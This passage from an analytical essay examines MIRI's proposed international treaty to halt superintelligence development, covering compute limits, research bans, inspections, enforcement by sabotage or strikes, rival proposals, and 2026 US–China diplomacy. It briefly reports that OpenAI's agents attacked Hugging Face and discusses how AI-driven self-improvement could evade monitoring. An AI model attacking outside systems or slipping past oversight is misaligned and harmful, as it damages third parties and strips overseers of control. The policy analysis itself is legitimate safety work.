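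Estimates of this rate vary widely. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute required halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of 4.5 months. The table shows how much the choice of estimate affects the results.

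| Time for the required compute to halve | Share still needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s for a model that takes two years today |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | About 1/6 | 4 months |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 1/27 | 27 days |
| 4.5 months | 1/256 | 3 days |

Progress may also be slower for the small training runs that matter most here. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. But a small model can learn from the answers of large ones, which the draft leaves in use. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

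The technical body could lower its limits as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring more people's computers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues expect that continued improvement would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor those. So they conclude that a lasting halt has to restrict research as well.

### Restricting research

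The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They point out that American law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. No court has settled whether this is constitutional. To check compliance with a ban on AI research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This may be practical because the leading companies employ only about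 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

The ban would probably slow progress a great deal even if some people broke it, since most researchers want a legal job and colleagues they can talk to. But a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers could escape notice, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Self-improvement creates a larger gap in monitoring. Watching 5,000 people makes sense while people do the research, but if AI agents do it, a government or company could run a secret programme with a handful of staff and a data centre that appears to be doing legal work. In August 2025, MIRI could reasonably think that running existing models would not substantially advance superintelligence. That is much harder to assume now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's research.

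Scher and colleagues had warned about this. They wanted a halt before anyone trained a model that could automate AI research, because inspectors would otherwise have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. They thought such checks might become far more expensive or even impossible. The events of 2026 support the warning but also make the draft out of date. A halt now would probably need to restrict the use of the strongest existing models, which would be much more intrusive and burden their users far more.

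### What happens to a country that cheats

Any country in the coalition could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The country being inspected would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and could face at most 20 inspections of this kind a year. However, the Council makes these decisions by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. Both would also run their own intelligence operations, which might reveal a violation but would not give inspectors access to the site.

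If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. The draft also lets individual countries take "Protective Actions" against anyone who is building superintelligence or about to start, including countries outside the treaty. These could be cyberattacks, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes. The country that acts would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

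That last promise is hard to believe in the most important case. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on the basis of secret intelligence, China could dispute the evidence, and the Council could not rule against either country unless both agreed. The promise would be more credible against a smaller country that was trying to build superintelligence while the two large powers held back.

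A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters first, and others could still attack it if it went on to develop dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could make leaving harder by installing switches in each other's data centres to permanently disable the chips.

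### How the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date. The proposal leaves the conditions for lifting the restrictions open to debate but suggests four: several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work for superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

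The draft specifies three parts of an explicit strategy more precisely than the AI companies' frameworks do: who acts, what triggers the action and how far it goes. It is much vaguer about the restart, because it does not say how many years of success are enough or how to tell that experts agree. Changes also need consensus, so one government could keep the halt in place after the other thought it should end.

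The evidence for a restart might also be weak, because researchers could study only existing models and new ones below the limits during the halt. MIRI's own case against current plans relies on the premise that tests on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. A good record with weak systems would therefore leave the same doubt, unless researchers also developed a theory explaining why their methods should keep working. The proposed global project would help by proceeding in small steps, but somebody would still have to decide when to take the first one.

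### Three rival plans

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a less restrictive limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but let developers keep building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He suggests capping training at 10^27 operations and running a system at 10^20 operations a second, about the output of 100,000 H100 chips. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

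Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, so it would disrupt far less of the industry and would be easier to check, since only very large data centres could exceed it. It also leaves a much smaller margin of safety. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take only 10^24 in a little over six years. His plan would have to lower the cap over time or rely on liability to deter people from building dangerous systems below it. Liability works well for ordinary accidents, but it could not be enforced after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

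*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes continuing development under controls. This would provide better evidence than a halt, because researchers could test their methods on slightly stronger models at each step. Countries would also have less reason to cheat, since none would have to give up progress completely. But continued development would produce models that are better at AI research. Inspectors would also have to distinguish approved research from forbidden research inside the same data centres, whereas under a halt any large training run would be a violation. Controlled development therefore needs better monitoring than a halt, and that monitoring must improve at least as fast as the AI does.

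In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any country that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could escalate to strikes on data centres. They think something like this already restrains the great powers, and it has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement.

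Barnett and Scher list this scheme as one of their four courses but worry that it may be unstable. It works only if countries can see and reach each other's projects. A company's security would have to keep out terrorists and thieves but be weak enough for a foreign government to get through. Self-improvement also makes the timing worse. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a rival watching from abroad would presumably take longer to notice that a research programme had begun to accelerate.

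MIRI's treaty also ultimately relies on the threat of sabotage, but it adds inspections and a public list of forbidden activities, so countries would have to guess less. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has recently expressed more concern about control in general. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

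### Would countries keep to it?

Whether a country gains by cheating depends on how dangerous its leaders think the technology is, as in Conitzer's two-player game. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make leaders stop. Most leaders would probably agree if they believed that figure and believed that their own project carried the risk. But a government could accept the 10 per cent as an average and still think its own engineers were more careful than everyone else's.

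The draft encourages countries to join by letting members buy and use AI chips, which the coalition would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. The agreement would need nearly everyone to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

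**The agreement would concentrate power in its enforcers.** Two governments would control the world's supply of AI chips, approve large training runs and decide which research was legal. They would also keep their existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could misuse these powers, and suggest more openness, shared control between countries and limits on what each authority may do. They mainly reply that the current path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power.

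This reply will persuade people who expect companies to solve alignment soon. It is less useful to MIRI, which thinks an aligned superintelligence is unlikely on the current path, so hardly anyone would end up controlling one. The better argument for MIRI is that an oppressive government is easier to recover from than extinction. That is true of most governments in history, but a government with today's AI and a monopoly on its use might last longer than most.

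A halt would delay the benefits of more general AI systems, though people would keep existing AI and research on specific applications. If better AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a ten-year halt would mean 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. In a population of eight billion, a 0.75 per cent chance of extinction carries the same number of expected deaths. On these invented figures, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

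This favours a halt for anyone who puts the risk anywhere near 10 per cent, but only if the halt works. If it collapsed after ten years with a secret project in the lead, people could have endured all the drawbacks of the halt for little or no reduction in risk. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project win and abandoning the treaty to compete with it.

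MIRI wants a halt mainly to allow more time for alignment research. Researchers could spend years studying the failures of today's models without training new ones. Today's models are capable enough for this research to be useful, so Amodei's 2023 objection to a pause, on the grounds that researchers could not learn much from such weak models, no longer applies.

Some of that work might produce better training methods and so fall under the research ban. The technical body could permit such projects under supervision, but inspectors would then have the same trouble telling safety work from capability work as under Anthropic's waiting period. Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer to prepare for a much longer one, because ending a halt early is easier than extending one that governments planned to be short.

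### What governments have agreed to

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. Governments have since begun to discuss parts of it. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president published. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

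An industry off-switch includes verification and thresholds, but a meeting of governments cannot stop a training run. The statement contains no threshold and gives nobody the power to order a stop. It also does not directly propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the statement when it came out.

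In a statement on 24 September, Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but asked for practical solutions. Four days later the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately.

The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, have been talking to each other. In late September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He says they expect to compare methods of testing models before release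 and are setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a formal session. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. The main result Bessent described afterwards was an understanding that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

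Neither country has agreed to slow down. In September Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He sounded more flexible after meeting Xi, saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's belief that everyone loses if anyone builds superintelligence too soon.

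American chip policy still treats China as a competitor. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Enforcing these rules should teach officials more about where chips are, which would be useful for a register. But the rules also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which could undermine MIRI's plan to track new chips because the plan depends on there being very few manufacturers. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

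A halt has some support in Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. An American law could stop American companies, but MIRI estimates that it would gain only about six months unless China stopped too.

Scher and colleagues also describe how countries might reach the treaty they propose in stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders jointly rule out certain uses of AI. In the second, they open secure channels and warn each other before major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only in the third. The understanding in Shenzhen and the planned incident channel resemble parts of the first two stages, but neither government has publicly offered to notify the other of a training run.
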